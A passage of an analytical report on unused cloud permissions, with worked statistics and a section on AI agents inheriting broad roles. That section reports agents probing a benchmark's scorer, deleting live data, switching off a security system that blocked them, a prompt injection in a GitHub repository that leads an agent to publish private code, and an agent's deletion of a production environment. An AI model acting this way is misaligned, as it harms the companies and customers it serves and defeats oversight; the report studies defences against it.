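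| Tenable, 2026 | 18% have risky roles open to AI services | Organisations | Customers | 90 days for dormancy | Included | Yes | Cloud security software |
| Datadog, 2024 | Over 18% over-privileged | AWS virtual machines | Customers | None | Use ignored | Yes | Monitoring and security software |
| Datadog, 2026 | 30% have a key over three years old | AWS users with an active key | Customers | None | Included if the key is active | No | Monitoring and security software |
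| D'Antoni and colleagues, 2024 | At most about 5% used | Actions | 11 volunteered roles | Three months | Probably none | No | Cloud services (AWS) |

Every publisher in the table offers a tool that finds the kind of problem the publisher measured. Offering the tool gives the publisher access to records that outsiders can't see, and a reason to put the most alarming of several correct figures in the headline. Correct figures can vary widely, even for a single company.

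### One hundred identities under seven definitions

Suppose a company has 100 workload identities. Fifty are administrators that each hold 40,000 permissions (about the number in Microsoft's 2023 catalogue) and use 40 of them. Another 30 each hold 200 and use 20. The last 20 also hold 200 each but are dormant.

The company can pool all the permissions and divide those used by those granted:

*(50 × 40 + 30 × 20) ÷ (50 × 40,000 + 50 × 200) = 2,600 ÷ 2,010,000 = 0.13%*

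It can also work out each identity's usage ratio and take the mean:

*(50 × 0.1% + 30 × 10% + 20 × 0%) ÷ 100 = 3.05%*

The mean is more than 20 times the pooled figure, although both cover the same identities over the same period. The other definitions in use also give different results.

| What someone counts | Result | Published figure of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions used, pooled | 0.13% | Possibly Microsoft's 1% and 2% |
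| Mean of the individual ratios | 3.05% | Possibly Microsoft's 1% and 2% |
| Permissions used, administrators left out | 6% | Sysdig's 10% for users in 2023 |
| Identities that use under 5% of their permissions | 70% | Microsoft's 90% in 2021 |
| Identities with any excess permission | 100% | Unit 42's 99% |
| Dormant identities | 20% | Microsoft's 80% and 40% |
| Administrator identities | 50% | Microsoft's "over 50%" |

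Administrators hold 99.5% of the permissions in this company, so the pooled figure depends almost entirely on how many of theirs they use. If the 30 limited identities began using every permission they hold, the pooled ratio would rise only from 0.13% to 0.40%, while the mean would rise from 3.05% to 30%. Without administrators, the other 50 identities have a pooled ratio of 6%. Adding just one administrator lowers it to 1.28%, or 1% if rounded to a whole number.

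The 11 roles that D'Antoni and colleagues studied at AWS show the same effect in real data. After the cuts, the roles together kept about 5% of their actions, but the average role kept 24%, and a vendor could have used either as its headline figure.

### What "1%", "2%" and "99%" mean

Of the 100 identities in our example, 50 use 0.1% of their permissions, 30 use 10% and 20 use none. The mean is 3.05%, but no identity uses that share. None uses 1% either, though someone who reads that identities use 1% of their permissions will probably assume that a typical one does.

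Microsoft doesn't say whether it pooled or averaged to get its 1% figure or the 2% figure a year later. If it pooled, the result mostly reflects administrators, and a team whose programs run under narrow roles could learn little from it. If it averaged, a low result might be a reason to delete dormant accounts more than to trim roles.

Unit 42's 99% is a share of identities, while Microsoft's 1% is a share of permissions. The two are easy to confuse because 1% of permissions used means 99% unused. In our example the two measures give similar results, 100% of identities and 99.87% of permissions, but they would be far apart if identities used nearly all their permissions.

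Publishers have mixed up these units. CloudKnox (2021) announced in a press release that more than 90% of organisations used less than 5% of their permissions, although the finding was about identities. Microsoft published the same finding with a chart that included the words "95% of permissions are unused". That doesn't follow from the finding either, since a few heavily used roles could hold most of the permissions.

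### How a figure can change when practice doesn't

The next table starts from the same 100 identities. The company takes no action in the second and third rows and makes a real improvement in the last two.

| What changes | Pooled ratio | Mean ratio | Any excess | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13% | 3.05% | 100% | 20% |
| Providers add 11,000 permissions to the catalogue | 0.10% | 3.04% | 100% | 20% |
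| The publisher leaves out administrators | 6% | 6% | 100% | 40% |
| The company deletes its dormant identities | 0.13% | 3.81% | 100% | 0% |
| The company cuts its administrators to 200 permissions each | 13% | 13% | 100% | 20% |

The pooled ratio makes a company look about a fifth worse when the providers release new services, and it doesn't reflect the deletion of 20 abandoned identities at all. The share of identities with any excess stays at 100% throughout, even after the company removes nearly all of its administrators' rights.

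Sysdig (2024) reported that the unused share had risen from 90% to 98% and called this a trend that had "worsened year over year". Reversing the third row of our example by adding the administrators back produces a similar rise, from 94% to 99.87%, without any change in what the company does.

Averages can also fall because a vendor has gained customers. Suppose a vendor has 100 customers with an average usage ratio of 2%. Over the next year they clean up and reach 3%, but another 300 organisations join with a ratio of 1%, the same as they had before. The vendor's new average is

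*(100 × 3% + 300 × 1%) ÷ 400 = 1.5%*

The vendor could report that usage had dropped by a quarter even though no organisation had got worse and a hundred had improved. It could avoid this by following the same customers from year to year. Microsoft did so for its Permission Creep Index but not for its usage ratios.

### Who is in the samples

The large samples consist of organisations that had already dealt with a security or monitoring company, and how they came to do so affects the results.

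The organisations that asked for the risk assessments behind Microsoft's first two reports may have been unusually worried or unusually careful, which would bias the gap between permissions granted and permissions used in opposite directions. But Microsoft offered the assessments as part of a product trial, which probably made the gap larger, because organisations trying the product hadn't yet used it to remove unused permissions. A similar organisation that had had the product for a year should have a smaller gap.

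Companies that pay for permissions software can see which of their permissions are unused and have a budget for dealing with them, so the gap that Microsoft measured in 2023 is likely to be smaller than the gap at comparable companies without such a tool. This applies less strongly to the figures from Sysdig, Tenable and Palo Alto Networks, which sell broad security products, because a customer may have bought one to find software flaws and never looked at the pages about permissions. Datadog's sample should be the least affected because it includes companies that bought only monitoring or log storage.

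Vendors' customers are also probably larger than the average cloud user, which inflates every figure that counts organisations with at least one bad key or role. The effect on usage ratios is harder to guess. Large companies collect more abandoned accounts, but they can also afford specialists to write narrow roles, while a firm with three engineers may run everything with administrator permissions.

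Customers may also connect only some of their accounts. If a company connects its production systems and leaves out old test projects, where forgotten identities tend to collect, its share of dormant identities will look too low. Such effects are hard to judge when publishers say little about their data. SC Media (2026), for example, describes the sample for Tenable's latest report only as anonymised telemetry from public cloud and enterprise environments.

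None of these biases seems large enough to overturn the finding that most permissions go unused. If organisations outside Microsoft's sample used 10% of their permissions, five times the share it reported, they would still leave 90% unused. To use half, they would have to use 25 times the reported share. Comparisons over time are much less reliable, because a bias of one percentage point could account for the whole difference between Microsoft's 1% and 2%.

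A vendor benefits commercially if companies in general appear to be in trouble and its own customers appear to be improving. In its 2024 report, for example, Microsoft called the unused permissions an attractive target for attackers and credited its own product with the drop in dormant identities.

### Do larger gaps lead to more or worse breaches?

Security teams want to reduce breaches, and a smaller gap is only useful to them if it does that. For one identity over a year,

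*expected damage = chance that an intruder takes it over × damage the intruder can then do*

Excess permissions mainly affect how much damage an intruder can do after breaking in. They don't make it easier to guess a password or exploit a flaw in a web application. However, each dormant identity with a working credential gives intruders another way in.

Suppose each of our 100 identities independently has a 0.1% chance of being taken over in a year. The company can delete the dormant identities or cut the administrators' permissions.

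| | Chance of any takeover | Chance that an intruder gets an administrator | Pooled usage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9.5% | 4.9% | 0.13% |
| After deleting the 20 dormant identities | 7.7% | 4.9% | 0.13% |
| After cutting the administrators to 200 permissions each | 9.5% | 0% | 13% |

Deleting dormant identities reduces the number of breaches but doesn't change the pooled ratio. Cutting the administrators' permissions raises the ratio a hundredfold and makes breaches much less harmful, but doesn't make them less frequent. This assumes that no identity can use its remaining permissions to make itself an administrator again. Even in this simple model, a company's usage ratio poorly predicts how often intruders get in.

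The separation isn't complete, since an intruder may use one identity's permissions to take over others. Datadog found that 14% of organisations on AWS ran virtual machines in the account that manages all their other accounts, where a single compromised machine can lead to the loss of everything. In such cases excess permissions let an intruder control more identities, although they don't explain how the intruder got the first one.

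Statistics on how cloud incidents begin mostly cover weaknesses other than excess permissions. Sysdig cites a Google Cloud report in which attackers used weak or missing credentials to enter 47% of the environments they compromised in the first half of 2024. Datadog cites Google Cloud's estimate that 44.5% of cloud incidents in the first half of 2026 began with an exploited software flaw. Neither kind of entry depends on how many permissions an identity leaves unused. Datadog also reports that the median number of serious flaws in a cloud workload rose from 4 to 16 during 2026. If more flaws lead to more break-ins, the expected damage from an excess permission rises even if the permission itself doesn't change.

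In 2024, Sysdig claimed a closer connection, writing that a majority of severe cloud incidents are "tied to the failed management of identities, access, and privileges". It gave no data for this. The year before, it had quoted a forecast from the research firm Gartner that such failures would cause 75% of security failures by 2023, up from 50% in 2020. That figure is a prediction rather than a count of incidents, and the category is so broad that it includes weak passwords and leaked keys. The 2024 edition's chapter on identities mentions an Iranian group that broke into American water authorities because nobody had changed the default password on a control device, a break-in that removing unused permissions would not have prevented.

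Unit 42 also says that misconfigurations are central to most known cloud incidents and that badly written access policies are often to blame. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much excess permissions contributed. If 99% of identities have excess permissions, about 99% of breached identities will have them too, even if the excess has no effect.

Detecting whether excess permissions affect the risk of takeover requires comparing identities with and without them, which is difficult when 99% have them. Only about 6,800 of Unit 42's 680,000 identities had no excess permissions. If each identity had a 0.1% chance of takeover per year, that group would have about seven takeovers a year, and the rest would have 673. If having no excess halved the risk, the group would have three or four, a difference that could easily be chance. Comparing administrators with other identities, or Datadog's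 over-privileged machines with the remaining 80% or so, would be much more informative.

Microsoft found that virtual machines exposed to the internet were 6.5 times as likely to be compromised as machines that weren't. Its three reports on permissions contain no similar comparison of identities with large and small gaps between the permissions they're granted and those they use.

Such a figure would not by itself show that unused permissions cause breaches. In the same report, Microsoft says organisations with 16 or more data security tools had 2.8 times as many data security incidents as those with fewer, and blames the fragmented tools. But large companies buy more tools and also have more data to lose, so size could explain part of the difference. A study of permissions would face the same problem. Companies that never remove old permissions may also be slow to fix software flaws. Unused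 permissions would then predict breaches they didn't cause, and removing them would prevent fewer breaches than the correlation suggested.

Incident logs could provide more direct evidence. For each break-in, an investigator could list the intruder's actions and check which ones the identity had never performed before. Right-sizing would have blocked those actions. For our backup job, they would include creating virtual machines to mine cryptocurrency, but not deleting snapshots, which the job does every night.

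This count would separate how attackers got in from the damage they did. Sysdig describes a breach at a US federal agency in which Iranian attackers entered through Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, then installed a cryptocurrency miner and stole credentials. Permissions played no part in how they got in. How much permissions mattered afterward depends on what the attackers could do with the stolen credentials, which Sysdig doesn't describe.

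A company can remove an administrator's unnecessary rights without waiting for such a study, since an intruder can't use a permission the identity lacks. But it would need one to judge how many weeks to spend trimming ordinary roles rather than fixing software flaws or deleting old keys.

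## What the permissions gap implies for agents with broad access

The case for removing unused permissions from a role changes when an agent takes it over. Suppose a company replaces its backup script with an agent told to keep the backups running and the storage bill low. The agent gets the script's role, which has 200 permissions. The script used 12 of them in a year, and the other 188 include permission to delete the company's databases.

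In normal operation the script would never delete a database, because its code contains no call to do so. Its surplus permissions mattered only if an intruder used them or a bug triggered them. The agent has no fixed list of calls. It decides each night what to do, and can delete an old database if it concludes that the database is wasting money. A mistake, a misleading piece of text or an over-ambitious plan can lead it to use any permission it holds. If that is right, the habits that gave the script 188 unnecessary permissions become more dangerous once an agent inherits its role.

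### Ordinary programs make unintended calls too

This contrast somewhat understates the risk from ordinary programs. An attacker can sometimes use specially crafted input to make a program run other commands, as happened with Log4Shell, and someone who steals the program's credential can use its permissions directly. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* describes a 2025 case in which someone planted malicious instructions for a language model in an AWS coding extension. AWS traced this to an overly broad GitHub token in a build service's configuration, so the excess permission that made it possible belonged to an ordinary build process.

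An agent is exposed to the same attacks as other workload identities, and it can also cause harm through its own wrong choices. The previous section assumed that each identity has a 0.1% chance of being taken over in a year. If an agent performs 10,000 tasks a year, its own errors add less risk than a takeover does only if fewer than one task in ten million leads to a harmful call (0.001 ÷ 10,000).

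Current models are unlikely to be that reliable. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use only the authority a task needs. This reduced "excess-authority events" from 4.56% to 0.79%. If 0.79% of our agent's tasks involved such an event, it would have 79 a year. Most would be harmless, but if even one in 10,000 did serious damage, we would expect 0.0079 such accidents a year, about eight times the chance of a takeover. The one in 10,000 is a guess, and test tasks may lead a model to exceed its authority more often than everyday work does.

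### How agents come to use permissions they don't need

Some errors come from the agent's own judgement. *InfraBench* (2026) tested agents on infrastructure work such as repairing databases. In the logs of 515 trials, the researchers flagged 27 actions, 22 of which probed the software that scored the test. Three others destroyed files, for example by deleting live data from one copy of a database or wiping a machine to force it to rejoin its group after a network fault. The other two switched off a Linux security system across a group of seven machines because one of its rules was blocking the agent. These last five actions amount to about one per 100 trials, but the researchers didn't keep a complete record of what they reviewed, so there may have been more.

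*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) reports that agents on a shared computing cluster issued "rm -f", a command that deletes files without asking for confirmation, 4.3 times as often as people did. This is weaker evidence of danger, because much of the deletion may have been agents clearing up their own temporary files, and agents may issue more commands of every kind.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* found that models chose over-privileged tools more often after a temporary error. If a request to copy a snapshot times out, our script will retry it or stop, but an agent might look for another way to make the copy. An agent with more permissions will find more ways to do so.

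Other people can also mislead an agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a reported attack in which an instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The agent's credential covered all of them, although its task concerned only one. The attacker did not need to steal the credential or find a flaw in the agent's code.

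Testing an agent before giving it a role helps less than testing a script does. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) points out that an agent may act differently on identical inputs because of random sampling in the model, differences in the surrounding text, or a model update.

### When tools limit an agent more than its role does

Many agents can't use most of their role's permissions. Suppose our shop's customer-service agent has a role with 50 permissions but only one tool, which takes an order number and returns that order. The tool's code makes only one kind of database call, so the agent can't use the other 49 permissions any more than a script could. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends limiting tools further for each task, so that an agent can't use the email tool when its task doesn't require it.

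The protection depends on how general the tools are. A tool that runs any command the agent writes lets the agent use every permission the role has, whatever the limits of the other tools. If the agent runs on a virtual machine and can send requests to the local address that issues the role's credentials, it can get those credentials and call the cloud directly. One general tool among ten narrow ones may therefore be enough to expose all 50 permissions.

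GitHub's MCP server connects agents to GitHub. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, an agent whose user signs in with a common type of broad token gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs two read-only tools, or about 5% of the total. If the user has 50 repositories and every tool works in each of them, the task needs about 0.1% of the possible combinations of tool and repository (2 ÷ 2,000).

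The argument is therefore strongest for coding and maintenance agents, which need general tools to be useful. It is much weaker for an agent that only looks up orders, and measuring that agent's cloud role would overstate the danger.

### Two maintenance tasks with different needs

Recent activity is a good guide to the permissions a program needs if it does the same job every night, but it is less reliable for an agent, whose next request may be unrelated to the last.

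Suppose a maintenance agent has spent 90 days deleting old disk snapshots, which takes two permissions, one to list snapshots and one to delete them. The company trims the agent's role to those two. The next day an engineer asks the agent to replace the security certificate on the shop's website, which is about to expire. The agent needs three other permissions for this, to read the existing certificate, import a new one and attach it to the system that receives the site's traffic.

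| | Permissions in the trimmed role | Needed | Missing | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old snapshots | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the certificate | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The trimmed role grants exactly the permissions the first task needs. For the second task, it lacks permissions the agent needs and still lets the agent delete snapshots, which the task doesn't require. Developers who changed a script to handle certificates could update its role at the same time, but an agent's needs change whenever someone types a new request.

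A longer observation window would help if both tasks had come up before, but the role would then hold all five permissions during each task. The same task can also need different permissions from one month to the next. For example, after a model update, the agent might replace the whole traffic system instead of only its certificate.

### Why a high usage ratio doesn't make an agent safe

Suppose the agent handles 20 kinds of task, each of which needs four permissions that no other task needs. It holds exactly these 80 permissions and uses them all within 90 days, so its usage ratio is 100% and its permissions gap is zero. But during any one task it needs only four, and a mistake or a planted instruction could lead it to misuse any of the other 76, which are 95% of its permissions.

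A high ratio of used to granted permissions is more informative for a fixed program than for an agent. If a fixed program uses every permission it holds, each one at least corresponds to a call in its code, which somebody can read. An agent's log can also include calls it should never have made, like the shop agent's exports of the whole order table, and a right-sizing tool will keep the permissions for those calls too.

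*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* treats repeated use only as evidence that the agent needs a permission. The agent's owner decides separately whether it is safe for the agent to hold that permission permanently. A low usage ratio is still informative, because if an agent has done varied work for a year without using a permission, the company can probably remove the permission or grant it only on request.

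### Do companies repeat their old habits with agents?

Organisations seem to be deploying AI before restricting what it can do, at least according to surveys. In the survey that Zorz describes, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI, making it the least popular option. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, says organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Teams have left broad permissions on ordinary programs for much the same reason.

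The published gaps alone don't show how much risk an agent poses. Dormant identities account for part of the gaps, and they pose no new danger until somebody assigns them to an agent. Many agents also get newly written roles, and nobody appears to have counted how many inherit existing ones. What an inherited role allows matters more than how many of its permissions are unused. If the 188 unused permissions only let the backup agent view settings, it could waste time but couldn't destroy anything.

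### The Kiro outage

Kiro is an AWS coding tool whose agents can carry out changes as well as write code. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, went down in one region. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, linked the outage to Kiro.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers also didn't need the approval from a second person that AWS normally required.

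Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same thing. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using "a role with broader permissions than expected", and that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting. Amazon did not say whether the engineer had turned that setting off or had approved the deletion. A spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters, but TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

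The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another AWS tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon had also said that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if only Amazon's staff used whatever broke.

The two sides disagree more about who was to blame than about what happened. According to the press account, the outage required both a role with permission to delete the environment and a decision by Kiro to delete it rather than make a smaller repair. If the role had lacked that permission, AWS would have refused the call.

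Amazon is right that a person with this role could also have deleted the environment, but a deployment script with no delete step could not have done so by following its code, however broad its role. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no error rates for people or agents. Its explanation fits the argument about inherited roles, because an engineer had more access than intended and that access reportedly led to visible harm once an agent was working with it.

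It isn't clear that a permissions report would have flagged the role. An engineer who regularly rebuilds test environments uses the delete permission, and the usage ratio doesn't distinguish a test environment from one that serves customers. The two sides' accounts of the case also come from anonymous sources and from a company that sells both the cloud and the coding tool. The case shows how an agent with a broad role can cause an outage, but not how often this happens.

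### Whose permissions should the agent have?

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* distinguishes agents that act under their own identity from those that act on a user's behalf. A separate identity lets a company see in its logs what the agent did and shut it off without locking out an employee. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes network-repair agents that each have their own identity, may work only on certain devices and can make only a limited number of changes in a given time.

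A separate identity doesn't reduce permissions by itself. If AWS had given Kiro its own role and copied the engineer's permissions into it, the call would still have gone through. Each separate identity is also one more for a company to maintain and eventually delete, and the number of idle agents with working credentials suggests that many companies forget to delete them. This remedy is hard to test on its own because its effect depends on the permissions each identity gets.

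Limiting an agent to its user's permissions also keeps it from revealing data the user isn't allowed to see. If every employee can use an agent that reads the payroll system under its own identity, an employee with no access to payroll can ask it for a colleague's salary. An agent limited to that employee's permissions couldn't retrieve the salary. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* ties each agent's identity to a person's authority, partly for accountability. But the agent then inherits any excess permissions the person has, as reportedly happened with Kiro. The method also doesn't suit agents that work for no particular user, such as one that runs backups at 2 a.m.

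A company can limit an agent to what both the agent and its user are allowed to do. If a user holds 300 permissions, the agent holds 50 and they have 20 in common, the agent can use only those 20 while working for that user. This requires systems that check both identities on every request.

### Permissions for one task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) reports the most detailed test of granting agents permissions task by task. Before a task starts, a small language model reads its description and predicts which of 15 permissions it needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The agent gets only those permissions, and only if its department is allowed to have them. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks from a fictional company and tested it on 100 others. Each permission has a risk weight from one to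 three.

| What the agent receives | Weighted permissions removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 0% | 0% |
| Everything its department may use | 27.9% | 2% |
| What the model predicts | 84.2% | 21% |
| Predicted permissions that the department may use | 84.4% | 23% |

Fitting permissions to the task removed about three times as much as fitting them to the department. By weight, only about 11% of the permissions the model granted were unnecessary (an average of 0.53 of 4.89 points per task). But the percentage removed also counts permissions the task needed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. The last row is 0.2 points higher than the one above it only because the department limit removed permissions that two tasks needed.

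The main problem is that some tasks don't get all the permissions they need. At a company with 1,000 tasks a week, about 230 would stop or ask for more access. If each request took two minutes to review, that would be nearly eight hours of work. Before the test, Noyan decided that practical use would require fewer than 10% of tasks to be missing a permission and precision to be at least 90%. No setting met both requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general model, left only 11% of tasks missing a permission but granted more unnecessary ones.

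An attacker who can change the task description may also get the predicting model to grant whatever permissions the altered task appears to need. And the model has to choose permissions before work starts, when it may still be unclear what a repair will involve.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes letting an agent request more permissions as it works. Extra permissions expire after a set time and draw on a budget, and the agent can see how much of the budget each would use. In the paper's example, an agent repairing a program reads the code first, then asks for permission to change it. It holds write access for six minutes, compared with 20 if it had asked for everything at the start. These figures come from a simulation with invented settings, and the paper leaves open whether real models would adjust their requests to the budget.

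A company can also train the model to be more careful. Tu and Tu's training raised the share of test runs completed safely from 64% to 98%. Such training makes errors rarer but doesn't stop the ones that remain. A narrower role would block any that need a permission it lacks.

### Limits that no role can exceed

A company can use organisation-wide limits, such as AWS's service control policies, to forbid agents to delete anything that serves customers, whatever their roles allow. This doesn't require anyone to predict the agents' tasks. But it's hard to choose rules that don't also stop useful work.

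Noyan tested rules that forbid certain combinations of permissions. For example, an agent that can both read a database and send web requests could leak the data, so in most departments one rule removes its permission to send web requests. Adding the rules to the predicting model changed nothing, because the model had never granted a forbidden combination. When agents instead had every permission their department allowed, without the model, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

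Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair. They failed because the department held both, and the rule took away the one they needed. A system that applied the rule only when an agent tried to use the second permission would have allowed these tasks, but Noyan didn't test such a system.

An agent that reads private code and then loses access to the repository may still have the code in its context. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* therefore tracks what an agent has had access to during a session and uses that record to limit what it can publish. In its simulated attack, an agent gains access to eight private repositories, and the limit blocks it from publishing anything, even after that access ends. The same rule would stop an employee's agent from moving private code to a public project on purpose, so the owner would have to approve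 an exception.

The agent must also be unable to change the limit. The agents in *InfraBench* that turned off a security system had the permissions to do it. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* recommends running checks beneath the agent, at the system boundary, because agents tend to work around restrictions.

### Human approval

Amazon responded to the Kiro outage by requiring peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use. Its retail business later had a series of outages. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

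The retail business still tightened its reviews. An Amazon executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important systems, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. It adds that Amazon has cut over 30,000 jobs since October 2025, leaving fewer people to do the extra work.

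*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. That rate doesn't show whether users were careless, because if 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, the 70 they refused could include all of the harmful ones or none. But someone who approves about 13 requests for each one they refuse may stop reading them closely.

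Companies seem to be relying less on human approval. In Zorz's survey, 70% of respondents let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. In a survey by the training organisation SANS, reported in ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*, nearly four in ten organisations used human approval for agents' actions. Requiring approval only for dangerous actions would save reviewers' time. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* sorts actions into four classes, from read-only to destructive, and a company could use these classes to decide which actions need approval.

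### The remedies applied to Kiro

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests of such remedies should measure wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users, as well as attacks prevented. No test has compared all five on the same tasks, so the table applies each to the deletion that the Financial Times reported, assuming the newspaper's account is correct.

| Remedy | Would it have prevented the deletion? | Main cost |
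|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for Kiro | Only with a narrower role than the engineer's | Another identity to maintain |
| The engineer's permissions passed on | No, this was the reported arrangement | The agent inherits the person's surplus |
| Permissions per task | Yes, if they left out deletion | Some tasks lack a permission they need |
| A fixed limit on deletion | Yes, if Kiro couldn't change the limit | Legitimate rebuilds need an exception |
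| Approval by a second person | Probably, if the reviewer noticed the deletion | Reviewers' time, and delays |

A fixed limit on destructive actions is probably the best place to start for a company that can't do everything at once. The company can set this limit without predicting the agent's work, and few everyday tasks should require deleting a system that customers use. The company can then narrow permissions task by task where failures would do little harm, and require human approval only for the exceptions.

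Sometimes the task itself requires a dangerous permission. *OpenKedge* (2026) simulated an agent that proposed shutting down a cloud machine it believed to be unused, although other systems still depended on it. An agent that removes unused machines needs permission to remove machines, so trimming its role wouldn't prevent this mistake. OpenKedge's software checked the request against a live record of how the company's resources were connected and refused it. When the software approves a request, it issues a short-lived credential that covers only that action.
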